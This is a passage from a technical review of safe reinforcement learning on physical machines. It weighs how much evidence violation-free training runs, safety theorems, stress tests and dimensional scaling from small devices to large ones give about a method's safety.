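If the cost and its gradient are known exactly and the steps are small enough, a policy that starts safe remains safe after every update. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate both from trial episodes, and a guarantee can require a very large number of them. For a network with 14,600 parameters, 1,000 updates, an estimation error of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 260 million episodes per update, assuming each episode contributes at most 1 to each component of the gradient. At 10 seconds per episode, one robot would need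 more than 80 years for a single update. Mestres and colleagues say their experiments don't meet this condition, and that the guarantee is loose compared with the safety they achieved.

Their cost function also weakens the guarantee. A direct limit on the probability of violation tended to stall learning, so they used a cumulative cost that implies such a limit when every step has equal weight. But they discount later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, a violation at the end of a 500-step episode counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. By their formula, a nominal 5% limit on the probability of violation would then guarantee nothing. They also give a stricter version of the cost that restores the guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

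In simulation, with five seeds, RSGF-RL had substantially fewer violations than unconstrained PPO while learning to walk, and its return was eventually comparable. On the squatting task, it was safer than both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, and it performed better than CPO. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, but the right penalty varied by task. On the drone task, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable.

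On the real robots, the trained policies performed the whole-body skills and steered the drone around obstacles. Mestres and colleagues present this as successful transfer from simulation, but the experiments section gives violation rates only for the simulator.

Testing a policy on a robot after training it in simulation provides little evidence about safe exploration on hardware, because the exploration took place in simulation. Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 simulated episodes and violates a limit in 5% of them. The finished policy then completes ten trials on the robot without a violation. The hardware results would include no violations, although the same learning process on the robot could have caused them in 500 episodes.

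The hardware trials test whether the simulator is accurate enough for a policy to work on the real robot. That accuracy also matters for safe exploration, because methods such as SOOPER need a cautious policy to start from, and a simulator is the obvious place to train one.

In their 2026 work on excitation signals for the Aero 2, Langschwert and colleagues trained and evaluated their agents only in simulation and left tests on the real beam to future work. The agents learned to move the beam in ways that reveal its physical parameters. Two of the ten agents that had to estimate all three parameters collapsed to a policy that always outputs zero volts. The reported violation rate of 0.75% excludes these two. If they caused no violations, including them would lower the rate to 0.6%, but an agent that never moves the beam is useless for the task.

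### Why the violation figures can't be ranked

The table compares the recent experiments. Only the first three include learning on a device.

| | Schäfer and colleagues | Wendl and colleagues | Garg and colleagues | Mestres and colleagues | Langschwert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Testbed with one degree of freedom | Race car | Vehicle heat pump | Humanoid and drone | Aero 2, simulated only |
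| Limit | No violation, no passing the point of no return | Expected cost within budget | Pressure below 21 or 19 bar | Posture, height, obstacles, edge of arena | Pitch |
| Model or simulator | Yes, for the safe set | Yes, for the starting policy | No | Yes, for all training | Yes, for all training |
| Safe starting policy or action | A starting state from which safety is possible | Cautious policy | Safe first target | Not required | Not required |
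| Safe data set | No | Only in the version without a simulator | No | No | No |
| Where the agent learned | Device | Simulator, then device | Device | Simulator | Simulator |
| Learning runs | No figure in the abstract | 5 | 2 | 5, simulated | 10 per type of agent, simulated |
| Violations | No figure in the abstract | Cost constraint met throughout | None | Low rates in simulation | 0.3% to 16.8% of simulated evaluation episodes |
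| Convergence | Described as stable | Return about doubled | Within 2% of the best reward | Return usually comparable to PPO | 8 to 10 usable agents out of 10 |

The violation figures measure different things. Garg and colleagues report that the heat pump's pressure never exceeded its limit. Wendl and colleagues report that the race car's cost stayed within a budget, which may allow some violations, so the car could have hit a tyre once and still met its constraint.

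The number of decisions also differs. The heat pump's agent tried eight targets in one of its two runs, while an agent that sends a car 60 commands per second makes 36,000 decisions in ten minutes. The car's agent has many more opportunities to make a mistake, but most of its decisions barely change the car's course, so dividing violations by decisions wouldn't make the comparison fair either.

Some tasks also reward behaviour near the limit more than others, which explains why Langschwert and colleagues found a wide range of violation rates with a single safety penalty. Agents that had to estimate the beam's damping had the highest violation rate, and their peak angle averaged 36 degrees. Agents that had to estimate the effect of the voltage had the lowest rate and peaked at about 17 degrees. The heat pump's best target was far from its pressure limit, so violations were easier to avoid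 than if the target had been at the limit.

Prior knowledge also affects the violation count. The race car began with a policy that could already avoid the tyres, whereas an agent without one would have had to learn this on the track. A method with a higher count might therefore have solved a harder problem.

Ranking the methods would require testing them with the same device, limits, starting policy and number of steps. Wendl and colleagues came close to this in simulation, where they gave SOOPER and three other methods the same starting policy on five tasks and recorded the highest cost during training. SOOPER met the constraint on every task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of any other method that also met it. Repeating the comparison on hardware would mean letting the car hit the tyres under the less cautious methods, which is acceptable with a small car but not with most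 larger machines.

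## What a record of no violations proves

The heat pump's pressure stayed below its limit in both learning runs on the vehicle. The pressure could still exceed that limit in a third run, and statistics can put an upper bound on how likely that is. Doctors have to estimate the same kind of risk when a small trial of a new operation ends without a serious complication.

### The bound for zero events

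Suppose every trial has the same probability p of a violation, and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all pass without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a record would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation 3/n works for large n because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. At 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/n to surgeons for n above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* prefers a formula that allows other confidence levels.

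A trial can be an episode or a whole training run. If violations can happen at any moment, hours take the place of trials.

- 500 clean episodes leave a violation probability of up to 0.6% per episode.
- Five clean training runs leave up to 45% per run. (The approximation would give 60%, because five is too few for it.)
- 20 clean hours leave up to 0.15 events per hour.

The 45% is an upper bound, but even a method that violates its limit in 13% of runs has about a 50% chance of completing five in a row without a violation. With only two clean runs, as with the heat pump, the upper bound on the violation rate is 78% per run.

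These figures are upper limits, not best guesses. Suppose an owner must choose between a new method with five clean runs and an old one that violated the safety limit in 20 of 100 runs. If she treats 45% as the new method's violation probability, she will choose the old one, although the new one may be far safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire this way when people use them in later decisions.

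The paper's alternative is to start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the experimenter already believes about p, and update it with the data. It recommends putting all available information into the prior, partly because priors meant to express ignorance can give different limits. After five clean runs, one common prior of that kind gives an upper limit of 39% and another gives about 31%. An experimenter who counts her simulations as worth 20 clean runs on the device gets 11%. That limit is reasonable if the simulations deserve that much weight, but it is too low if the simulator leaves out the fault that matters, such as an overheating motor.

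### Comparison with a functional-safety target

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system doing its job, such as stopping a machine in time. IEC 61508 is the international functional safety standard for systems with programmable electronics. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes the standard's approach as measuring risk and reducing it until it is acceptable. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SIL), each with a band of permitted failure rates. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates how many hours of failure-free operation it takes to show that a system's failure rate is below each band's upper limit.

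| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Time for one device running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Testing alone takes about 3 million hours without a failure to show that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. After 20 hours without a failure, the upper limit on the rate is 0.15 events per hour, which is 150,000 times that target.

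The standard's targets cover only dangerous failures. A swing to 31 degrees violates the beam's 30-degree limit, but it is not dangerous. A machine may therefore meet the target even if it sometimes violates a cautious limit. Showing that it meets the target still takes the same 3 million hours, because the target rate determines the length of the test.

The standard sets targets per demand for functions that act only when needed, such as an automatic stop on the beam. Showing that the stop fails less than once in 100 demands takes 300 demands without a failure, which an experimenter could complete in five hours by triggering it once a minute. Collecting evidence about the stop is much easier than collecting evidence about everything the learner might do.

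Targets in aviation are stricter still. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years. Testing faster than real time can help if a system rarely receives an input. If it receives one a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target is about 1.3 years. The beam can't be tested faster than real time, because a swing takes as long in a test as in use.

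### When the premises of the bound fail

The bound assumes that trials are independent, have the same violation probability, and take place under the conditions in which the machine will later operate. A training run usually breaks all three assumptions.

Consecutive time steps are not independent, because a beam that is over the limit now will probably still be over it a tenth of a second later. Treating them as independent makes the machine look safer than the evidence justifies. For example, 500 clean episodes of 500 steps each, counted as 250,000 independent trials, give an upper bound of 1.2 violations per 100,000 steps. But if violations come in swings of 20 steps, the record only bounds the number of swings, and the correct upper bound is 24 violations per 100,000 steps.

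Episodes in the same run are also related, because they share a learner. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a learner that commits violations in half of its episodes, and the rest produce learners that never do. Five runs of 100 episodes each have a 33% chance of containing no violations. An experimenter who treated these as 500 independent episodes would report an upper limit of 0.6% on the violation rate, although the true average is 10%. To predict what a new run will do, she has to count runs instead of episodes, which gives the 45% upper limit.

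The violation probability also changes as the policy changes. If the episodes are otherwise independent, 500 without a violation still limit the average probability over training to about 0.6%, but the limit for the final policy is much weaker. If the agent used that policy only in the last episode, the limit is 95%, because only one episode tested it. If the policy barely changed over the last 50 episodes, the limit is 5.8%.

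The average overstates the risk of the final policy if the agent gets safer with practice, and understates it if the agent learns to work closer to the limit for a higher return. Safe-set expansion makes an underestimate likely because, by design, it takes the agent into less familiar states.

When a run has a few early violations, a trend fitted to the falling rate may not hold through to the final policy, because a policy update can make behaviour worse. Software engineers have fitted similar trends to failure rates as bugs are repaired, and those may not continue either. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

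A test makes a system look safer than it is if the conditions are milder than in normal use, and less safe if they are harsher. For example, 500 clean episodes with target angles up to 20 degrees provide little evidence of safety at 28 degrees. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test must have exactly the same mix of inputs as later use, not just a similar one. They give the example of software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. If that combination occurs in use but never in the test log, the software will fail even though every other input is the same.

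The bound also assumes that the experimenter detects every violation. If the sensor catches only half of them, the bound after 500 episodes with no recorded violations doubles to 1.2%. False alarms would inflate the count.

### Whether a proof makes counting unnecessary

Tests cannot show that a system meets the strictest safety targets, so an alternative is to prove that it does. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical uses such as airliners require formal mathematical validation. A proof can cover states that no test has visited, and it does not depend on hours of operation without a violation. But it applies to a physical machine only if the machine satisfies the proof's premises.

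SOOPER's safety theorem is a good example because Wendl and colleagues state its premises explicitly. If those premises hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode, though individual violations remain possible.

| Premise | Meaning | What tests on a device can show |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Random disturbances are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve with a fixed spread | Typical disturbances, but not rare ones |
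| Smoothness with known constants | A small change in state or action changes the next state, reward and cost by at most a known factor | The steepest change so far, but not the steepest possible |
| Limited complexity | The machine's behaviour belongs to a known family of functions and stays within a known bound | Whether the data contradict the bound, but not that it holds |
| Well-calibrated model | The true behaviour always lies within the model's margin of error | Whether this holds in states the machine has visited |
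| Safe prior policy | The cautious policy meets the budget under every model that fits the initial knowledge | How often the policy causes a violation on this device |

The zero-event bound applies to some of these checks too. If the experimenter compares 10,000 readings from the beam with the model's predictions and finds no large jolt, large jolts could still occur as often as three times per 10,000 readings, or about once every six minutes at ten readings per second.

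Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER's sensitivity to noise in simulation by adding a random error of up to a quarter of the maximum command to every action. SOOPER stayed within its budget on all five tasks. This is encouraging evidence that it can handle frequent disturbances of limited size, but little evidence about rare, large ones, because the test didn't include any.

The smoothness premise does not hold for the most common kind of cost. A cost that is 0 up to 30 degrees and 1 beyond it jumps at the limit, so no constant can bound how fast it changes. One of the simulated tasks on which Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER uses this kind of cost for entering a hazard zone. A designer can avoid the problem by using a cost that rises gradually.

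The theorem also specifies how large SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty has to be:

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar C$ is an upper bound on the cost of one step, γ is the discount factor, $d_S$ is the number of state variables, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and β is the factor that scales the model's uncertainty estimate into a margin of error wide enough to contain the truth. For the beam, with two state variables, γ = 0.99 and both $\bar C$ and β equal to 1, λ is about 239/σ. An uncertainty one tenth as large as the noise then adds about 24 to the estimated cost of a single step, while an actual violation costs 1. With a budget of 5, the cautious policy would take over almost every time until the model was extremely accurate. In a simulated cart-pole task, Wendl and colleagues treated the penalty as an adjustable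 setting and found that larger values made the agent meet its constraint more consistently but lowered its returns.

Calibration is the hardest premise to check, because it matters most in states the machine has not visited yet. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, warn that one common type of model is overconfident if its equations have the wrong form. For example, a beam model with no term for motor temperature would give smaller margins of error as it received more data from a cool motor. When the motor heated up, the model's errors would exceed those margins. The survey also lists the prior knowledge each type of method needs and the guarantee it can give. Model-free reinforcement learning needs almost no knowledge of the machine and has no built-in guarantee.

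The premise that the prior policy is safe is the easiest to test, because the experimenter can run the policy on the device. But this test counts violations, so a run with none has the same limits as any other record of no violations.

The theory behind RSGF-RL, which produced the humanoid and drone policies, has a similar gap. The experiments use too few trial episodes for the theorem and, as Mestres and colleagues state, do not meet its condition on the size of each update. The method also estimates costs and gradients with a systematic error, or bias, and they have no tight bound on it. The theorem allows the expected cost to exceed its limit by an amount that depends on this bias, which more episodes do not remove. Without a good estimate of the bias, nobody can calculate how large a safety margin to add.

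That guarantee also weakens with every update. If each update has a 0.1% chance of a bad estimate, the theorem guarantees nothing after 1,000 updates. To keep 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, the chance per update has to be 0.005% or less. The learned policies may still be safe, but the evidence for that comes from counting violations in simulation, not from the proof.

Some theorems have premises that are easier to measure. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study policies trained on a simplified model, such as one in which a drone tilts exactly as commanded. On the full system, a separate controller has to produce the tilt, and it does so imperfectly. They prove that

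$$P(\text{safe for } T \text{ steps}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D)$$

where δ is the permitted violation probability in the simplified model and $e_0$ is the controller's initial error. The constant α is the share of the error that remains after one step, and β (unrelated to SOOPER's β) is how much error a change in the command adds. D limits the total change in the commands, and L describes how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's path.

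Suppose δ is 0.05, L is 0.001 per degree, α is 0.5, β is 1, the initial error is zero and the commands change by 20 degrees in total. The guaranteed probability of safety is then 1 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.91. If the controller is slower and α is 0.9, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.75. An experimenter can estimate α and β from a short recording of commanded and actual tilt, without risking a collision. L is harder to establish because it has to hold in every state.

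Rabiei and colleagues restrict their guarantee to a finite number of steps because a system generally cannot stay within its limits forever when the noise is unbounded. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a proof that assumes it usually cannot show that the system will never violate those limits.

### Looking for violations on purpose

A proof extends the designer's knowledge to situations nobody has tried, and tests can show that some of that knowledge is wrong. Ladkin and Littlewood similarly write that statistical evaluation alone is rarely sufficient for critical software, and that knowledge of the software's internal workings is rarely if ever sufficient either.

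Proof and testing are easiest to combine when safety depends on a small part of the system. Johnson and Butler point out that formal verification is practical only for systems designed with it in mind. On the beam, a designer could prove that a simple filter keeps the pitch within 30 degrees under a given model, then test whether the real beam brakes as the model predicts. That is much easier than proving anything about the learner's neural network.

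A stress test checks such premises more efficiently than additional ordinary episodes do, because it creates the conditions in which a violation seems most likely. For the beam, these could include a warm motor, an extra weight on one side, a push near the limit or a delayed command.

Suppose the beam passes 25 degrees at 35 degrees per second under full upward voltage. With the simulation parameters of da Silva Lima and Bessa, it stops before 30 degrees if full reverse voltage arrives at once, but peaks near 32 degrees if the command is delayed by one time step. A filter that ignores the delay would mistakenly treat this state as recoverable. The experimenter can find the mistake in a few seconds by creating that state on purpose, while thousands of ordinary episodes might never reach it. The test is also unlikely to damage the hardware, because 32 degrees is well short of the maker's limit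 of 45.

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a stress test of this kind on software whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors jammed the signals, the software soon stopped working as intended. Running the software with the signals present would not have revealed the dependence, however many hours it ran without failure.

One violation in a stress test disproves a claim of "no violations under these conditions." A stress test without violations doesn't give a violation rate for normal use unless the experimenter also knows how often the tested condition occurs. Suppose delayed commands affect 1% of ordinary episodes, and the system completes 300 episodes without a violation while the experimenter delays commands in the same way. At 95% confidence, the violation probability in such episodes is at most 1%, so they add at most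 0.01% to the overall probability per episode. Showing the same bound with ordinary episodes would take 30,000 without a violation. The calculation covers only the condition the experimenter thought to test, so the other 99% of episodes need separate evidence.

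## What a small laboratory system shows about a larger one

A stress test on the beam shows how the beam behaves, but few people need a safe laboratory beam. Researchers usually hope to use the same method on something bigger, such as a crane or a chemical plant. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The method kept the small system within its limits while it learned.
2. The large system resembles the small one in every respect that matters for safety.
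3. So the method will keep the large system within its limits while it learns.

A conclusion about the large system can't be more certain than the evidence from the small one, and a few runs without a violation are compatible with a high violation rate. Even if the method has a perfect record on the small system, its safety on the large one depends on how similar the two systems are.

### The case for scaling up

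Engineers have long tested ships and aircraft as scale models. Dimensional analysis justifies this by restating a physical problem in quantities that have no units. Its central result is the Buckingham π theorem of 1914. If an equation links n physical quantities that involve r fundamental dimensions (in mechanics, usually mass, length and time), one can rewrite it as an equation between n − r dimensionless groups, each a product of powers of the original quantities. Two systems whose groups have the same values obey the same equation whatever their size, and engineers call them dynamically similar.

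Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, applied this to control policies. His main example is a pendulum that a motor swings up and balances:

$$ml^2\ddot\theta - mgl\sin\theta = \tau$$

Here θ is the angle from upright, m the mass, l the length, g the acceleration due to gravity and τ the torque of the motor. Dividing by mgl and measuring time in units of $\sqrt{l/g}$ gives

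$$\frac{d^2\theta}{d\tilde t^{\,2}} - \sin\theta = \tilde\tau, \qquad \tilde t = t\sqrt{\frac{g}{l}}, \quad \tilde\tau = \frac{\tau}{mgl}$$

Mass, length and gravity have disappeared from the equation. In Girard's problem they still matter in two ratios: the motor's greatest torque divided by mgl, and the weight that the objective puts on angle errors, also divided by mgl. If pendulums a and b agree on both ratios, the best policy $f_a$ for one gives the best policy for the other:

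$$\tau_b = \frac{m_b\, l_b}{m_a\, l_a}\; f_a\!\left(\theta,\; \dot\theta\sqrt{\frac{l_b}{l_a}}\right)$$

The engineer rescales the speed before it enters the policy and the torque after it leaves. The policy can be a black box, such as a neural network. Girard checked the result on nine pendulum problems, in three groups of similar ones. Each group had a basic pendulum, one twice as long and one twice as heavy. After rescaling, the best policies within a group matched, apart from small errors from the grid he used to compute them.

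*Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC* (Kir Hromatko, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to whole decision problems. Two problems count as similar if their states, actions, random disturbances, costs and discount factor have the same dimensionless form, in which case solving one also solves the other.

A predictive controller was tuned over 50 trials on a simulated model car 6 centimetres long, then run with the same dimensionless settings on a simulated car 4 metres long. The large car immediately drove close to the time-optimal racing line. In a second test, on a cart-pole, a controller that used ordinary units failed to swing the pole up after a slight change in scale, even after full training.

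For safe exploration, the argument can go further than these papers take it. If the learner receives only dimensionless observations and the limits grow in proportion to the machine, a training run on the large system has the same probabilities at every step as one on the small system, including the probability of a violation.

### A pendulum sixteen times as long

The table compares a 0.25-metre pendulum with a 4-metre one. Both have the same shape and material, with most of the mass at the end.

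| Quantity | Small | Large | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 m | 4 m | 16 |
| Time for one small swing, there and back | 1 s | 4 s | 4 |
| Delay with the same effect | 10 ms | 40 ms | 4 |
| Rotation speed in the same motion | 80° per second | 20° per second | 1/4 |
| Speed at the bottom after a fall from horizontal | 2.2 m/s | 8.9 m/s | 4 |
| Mass | 0.5 kg | 2,048 kg | 4,096 |
| Energy of that fall | 1.2 J | 80,000 J | 65,536 |

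A pendulum's timescale grows with the square root of its length, so the two pendulums' timescales differ by a factor of 4. A delay of 10 milliseconds on the small pendulum has the same effect as one of 40 milliseconds on the large one. If both use electronics with a 10-millisecond delay, the large pendulum is easier to control. It is also harder to disturb. A gust's force grows with the area it hits, and its torque is 4,096 times greater on the large pendulum. Gravity's torque is 65,536 times greater, so the gust's torque relative to gravity's is one sixteenth of what it is on the small pendulum.

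The time between decisions has to grow too, from 10 to 40 milliseconds, as Kir Hromatko and colleagues point out for similar systems in general. An engineer who keeps the 10-millisecond interval unknowingly changes the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, roughly the next 100 steps carry most of the weight in the agent's objective. At 10 milliseconds each, those steps cover a full swing of the small pendulum but only a quarter of a swing of the large one, so an overshoot at the far end counts for much less.

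Energy grows much faster with size than time does. Mass grows with the cube of length, and the height of the fall grows in proportion to length, so making the pendulum 16 times larger in every dimension multiplies the energy by 16⁴. The small pendulum might bruise a hand, while the large one hits with the energy of a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 37 kilometres per hour.

Perfect similarity between a small system and a large one preserves the number of violations but not the harm they do. If the small pendulum exceeds its angle limit by 3 degrees on 20 steps, so does its large counterpart. A cost of 0 or 1 per step gives both the same score, as would a cost based on the angle.

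The remedy of penalizing violations more heavily on the large machine undermines the case for transfer. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, 2025) includes the weights in the objective among the quantities that have to match. If the penalty for the large pendulum is 65,536 times heavier relative to the reward, the two problems are no longer similar, and the best policy for one may not suit the other. A budget of zero violations avoids this because it is the same at every scale, but it also rules out violations on the small system, where a low rate might otherwise have been acceptable.

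### Where similarity fails

Similar systems are rare because enlarging a machine changes some of its dimensionless groups. One example is the ratio of the stress from a structure's own weight to the strength of its material. The stress grows in proportion to length, so it is 16 times higher in the large pendulum, but steel doesn't get stronger with size. The equation of motion doesn't contain this ratio, so a large pendulum could repeat the small one's motion exactly and still crack at the pivot.

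Motors cause a more immediate problem. Suppose the small pendulum's motor can produce half the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it can hold the pendulum at rest up to 30 degrees from upright. The large pendulum needs a motor 65,536 times as strong to do the same. If a motor's torque grows only with its volume, a motor enlarged in the same proportions is 4,096 times as strong. That motor can hold the large pendulum at rest only up to 1.8 degrees from upright, so if the pendulum is at rest at 10 degrees, it will fall whatever the controller does. A policy that was safe on the small device would treat that state as harmless.

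Friction also has to match. For the cart-pole, Kir Hromatko and colleagues use two groups:

$$\Pi_1 = \frac{m_p}{m_c}, \qquad \Pi_2 = \frac{\mu_f}{m_c}\sqrt{\frac{l}{g}}$$

where $m_p$ and $m_c$ are the masses of the pole and cart, l is the length of the pole and $\mu_f$ is the friction coefficient. They keep the friction coefficient fixed when they lengthen the pole from 0.8 to 5 metres. To hold $\Pi_2$ constant, the cart may then become only 2.5 times as heavy, whereas a cart enlarged in the same material would be 244 times as heavy. The large system in their test is one whose masses they chose to make the theory apply.

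The same is true of their large car. They gave it a length and a mass, and the groups determined its motor and drag. The controller also planned with the same model the simulator used. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show that any real car resembles a 43-gram model car closely enough.

Pascoa and colleagues describe an earlier attempt with a physical model, in which Makarun and colleagues tuned a controller on a small vehicle and transferred it to a full-scale simulation. The transfer mostly worked, but the controller needed further tuning, probably because some properties of the small vehicle couldn't match the large one exactly. Some retuning is a minor drawback for ordinary performance but a serious one for safety, because it takes place on the large system with a controller that isn't yet right for it.

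Pascoa and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation and tested it, with and without rescaling its inputs and outputs, on a real pendulum with movable weights. In settings dynamically similar to the original, the rescaled policy worked as well as it had in the original setting. In other settings this performance was not guaranteed, but the rescaled policy still gave good results over a wider range than the unchanged one.

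This is the best physical evidence for the method, but it covers a small range. The pendulum's length varied from 0.31 to 0.44 metres, which changes its period by only 19%. In simulation, Pascoa and colleagues varied length and mass by a factor of ten in either direction. In both cases they measured reward, which can stay the same while a policy moves closer to a limit.

An engineer also has to know the large machine's properties before rescaling anything. In *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025) trained agents in dimensionless form on one simulated pendulum or cart-pole and found them robust when its properties changed. Their method assumes that the agent can observe those properties and that the properties stay fixed during an episode. If the large pendulum is 20% heavier than listed on its data sheet,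 every rescaled torque is 17% too weak. Such errors are common. For example, the H1 humanoid's mass differed from its maker's description by more than 8 kilograms.

Exact similarity isn't always necessary. Girard describes regimes, ranges in which one of the dimensionless groups has almost no effect. For example, if the motor is so strong that the best policy never uses its full torque, two pendulums don't have to match on motor strength. Pascoa and colleagues found that extra torque did no harm, because the policy didn't use it.

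They also propose a measure of how far apart two systems are, the distance between their lists of dimensionless groups:

$$d(\mathcal C_1, \mathcal C_2) = \lVert \tilde{\mathcal C}_2 - \tilde{\mathcal C}_1 \rVert$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal C}_1$ and $\tilde{\mathcal C}_2$ are the lists for the two systems. A distance of zero means that they are similar. A small distance isn't necessarily reassuring, because the measure gives every group the same weight. Lowering the motor-strength ratio from 0.5 to 0.03 is a distance of only 0.47, but it takes away nearly all the states from which the pendulum can recover. Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 5 is a distance of 4.5 and makes the pendulum safer.

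### More joints

Large machines often have more moving parts as well as longer ones, and rescaling can't make a one-joint device similar to a seven-joint arm. Some methods that work with one joint can't run with seven.

A feasible set, for example, can be computed in advance, as Schäfer and colleagues did for their one-joint testbed, and stored as a table with three axes per joint, for angle, speed and torque. With 100 cells per axis, the table has 10⁶ cells for one joint, 10¹² for two and 10⁴² for seven. At a millisecond per cell, a computer would take 32 years to check the two-joint table.

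Dimensional analysis helps only a little. Girard's policy for every possible pendulum depends on six quantities, or four once he removes the units. With 100 cells per axis, that reduces a table from 10¹² entries to 10⁸, but only because the policy covers many machines at once. For a single arm with fixed lengths and masses, the table has as many axes as before.

Several methods avoid tables, at different prices. The entries for the last three draw on the overview by Schoellig and colleagues.

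| Method | What replaces the table | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | A backup plan from the current state, computed at every step | Certainty that a plan will be ready in time |
| Barrier-function filter | One inequality for each limit | Certainty that some action satisfies all of them |
| Learned safety filter | A neural network that estimates future harm | Any formal guarantee |
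| Network that imitates a predictive controller | The controller's answers, learned in advance | Constraint satisfaction, unless a margin or a correction covers the network's errors |
| Bayesian controller tuning | A statistical model of a few controller settings | The freedom to learn a whole policy |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | A neural network trained by trial and error | Any built-in guarantee |

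The first two can keep a guarantee on a large machine if their models are good enough, but they have to solve a problem at every step, and that problem gets larger with the machine. Suppose a filter needs 5 milliseconds for one joint, and the work grows with the cube of the number of joints, as it does for many standard solvers. Seven joints then take 1.7 seconds, which is far too long if the machine needs a decision every 40 milliseconds. Special-purpose solvers can scale much better, but a test on one joint can't confirm that they do.

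*FAITH* gives a rare chance to follow one method from a tiny system to a big one. Zhang and colleagues train a network to estimate $Q_h(s,a)$, the worst harm that will still occur if the machine takes action a now and then behaves as safely as possible. The estimate has to satisfy

$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\left\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\right\}$$

where h(s) is the harm in the present state (above zero for a violation), and s′ is the next state. An action is acceptable if its $Q_h$ is zero or less. The network replaces the table, so its size needn't grow exponentially with the number of joints.

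On the smallest system, a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration, the filtered policy stayed safe in every evaluation episode that began in a recoverable state. Zhang and colleagues could calculate the true boundary of the recoverable states by hand, and the learned boundary was close to it in the states the system visited. They then used the method on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which stayed out of protected regions in 99.95% of walking episodes (two failures in 4,096). With a push at the start of each episode, the figure fell to 85.45%.

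The method still works on the larger system, a humanoid that, without a filter, was safe in only 80% of walking episodes and 22% of episodes with a push. But it did not keep the perfect record it had on the small system, and nobody knows how much of the shortfall is the method's fault, because some pushes may have been too strong for any controller. On the small system, an exact calculation shows which starting states no controller could have kept safe, so those failures can be separated from the method's mistakes. No such calculation exists for the humanoid, which makes its safety harder to assess.

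The same experiments show that a small test can underestimate how safe a method will be on a larger system. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a barrier-function filter that ignores limits on acceleration. With a gain of 3, this filter had no safe episodes on the small system. On the walking humanoid, a version with a gain of 5 was safe in 94.8% of episodes. The gains aren't directly comparable, and the training differed. The filter probably did worse on the small system because that task rewards the agent for crossing its limit, so every episode tests the filter fully. A walking robot often doesn't need to go near the protected region.

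### Hazards that a small device doesn't have

Even a large machine with only one joint may be able to do harm in ways that its small version can't. The beam's pitch limit depends only on the beam, but a robot's limits near people also depend on where those people are standing, which the robot can neither control nor observe perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues used boxes in place of a person in their demonstration on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The laser scanner updated 10 times per second and the controller issued 50 commands per second, so some commands relied on a scan almost a tenth of a second old. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers almost 15 centimetres in that time. The robot kept clear of the boxes and fell away from them after a strong push, but Zhang and colleagues report no safety statistics from the hardware. Their measure of harm also doesn't include how hard the robot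 would hit someone.

Parts that work safely alone can endanger each other. Suppose a learning controller cools one section of a plant and passes the warm water to a second section. It can keep its section's temperature within limits by sending away more heat than the second section can accept. The violation then happens in the second section and doesn't appear in the controller's log. A bench device with one moving part can't reveal this problem. Flexible structures add other interactions, such as the vibration of the mast lift.

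Other damage is slow or invisible. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention pumps that gradually lose efficiency and deposits inside pipes, neither of which a controller usually observes. An episode on the beam lasts 50 seconds and ends with a return to level. A thousand episodes contain almost 14 hours of operation, but none shows what happens in the second hour of continuous use. A policy that makes a gearbox vibrate slightly, within every stated limit, may cause it to fail after six months.

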